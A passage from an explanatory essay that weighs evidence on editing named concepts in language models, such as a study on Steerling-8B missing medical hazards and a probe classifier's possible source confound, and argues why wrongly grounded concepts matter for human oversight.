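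The numbers fit an even simpler explanation, that each edit merely caused the model to answer again. The model generated its words partly at random, so a small disturbance could change its answer. If each new answer had the same 36% chance of detecting any hazard, the edits would produce about 30 fixes and 30 losses on average, close to the result for random concepts.

The study is weak evidence about concept layers in general. Across the full dataset of 400 cases, Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely do the task even before the edits. The researchers also chose the target values for the edits from statistics rather than from the true concepts in each case, so the edits were not corrections in the usual sense. They attribute the failure partly to sparsity, since 99.92% of concept values were below 0.01. But with 33,732 concepts, that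 still leaves an average of about 27 active ones, which is plausible for a short text.

Other edits to language models have worked better. *TopK Language Models* (2025) reports that amplifying a single neuron associated with "work" made a model write much more about work when it continued the words "Once upon a time". This is good evidence that the neuron affects the text, but changing the subject of a story is easier than correcting a judgement. In a different model without named concepts, Basu and colleagues shifted the internal state towards its average in cases where the model had detected a hazard. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made the model miss only 4 of the 65 it had previously detected.

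They also trained a simple classifier on that model's internal values. It gave a random hazard a higher score than a random harmless case 98% of the time, although the model's own answers caught only 45% of hazards. They suggest using such a classifier to flag cases for human review, which wouldn't require edits. But the 98% may be too optimistic, because the classifier could partly be detecting where a case came from. Physicians wrote 92% of the hazard cases, while 73% of the harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would score about 83%. Basu and colleagues reasonably recommend that regulators ask for evidence that people can detect and correct errors with such tools, instead of assuming from a model's design that they can.

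These results show that editing named concepts can fail in a language model, but not that a reasoning shortcut or leakage caused the failure. To establish either cause, researchers would have to compare individual concepts with human labels and then set the concepts to their true values.

### Is this a special problem of concept-based models?

Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that shortcuts are a legitimate worry but regards them as a general weakness of neural networks. On this view, blaming concept-based models obscures where shortcuts come from and ignores existing research on robustness. The argument is about models that exploit misleading correlations, but much of it also applies to reasoning shortcuts. Shortcuts are a poor reason to choose a network without concepts, because such a network can have them too. A driving network without named concepts could also represent pedestrians and red lights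 the same way internally, and an ambulance system that reused those representations could confuse them too. With named concepts, reviewers can at least compare the "pedestrian" output with labelled images, and if they know the rules, they can count the possible shortcuts before training.

Wrongly grounded concepts call for particular caution in oversight because people act on the concepts' names. People don't read the unnamed values in an ordinary network as reasons for a decision, or use them to prove that an ambulance stops for pedestrians. An inspector with no record of pedestrians knows that she has to watch the footage, but an inspector with a log that lists only red lights may not think to.
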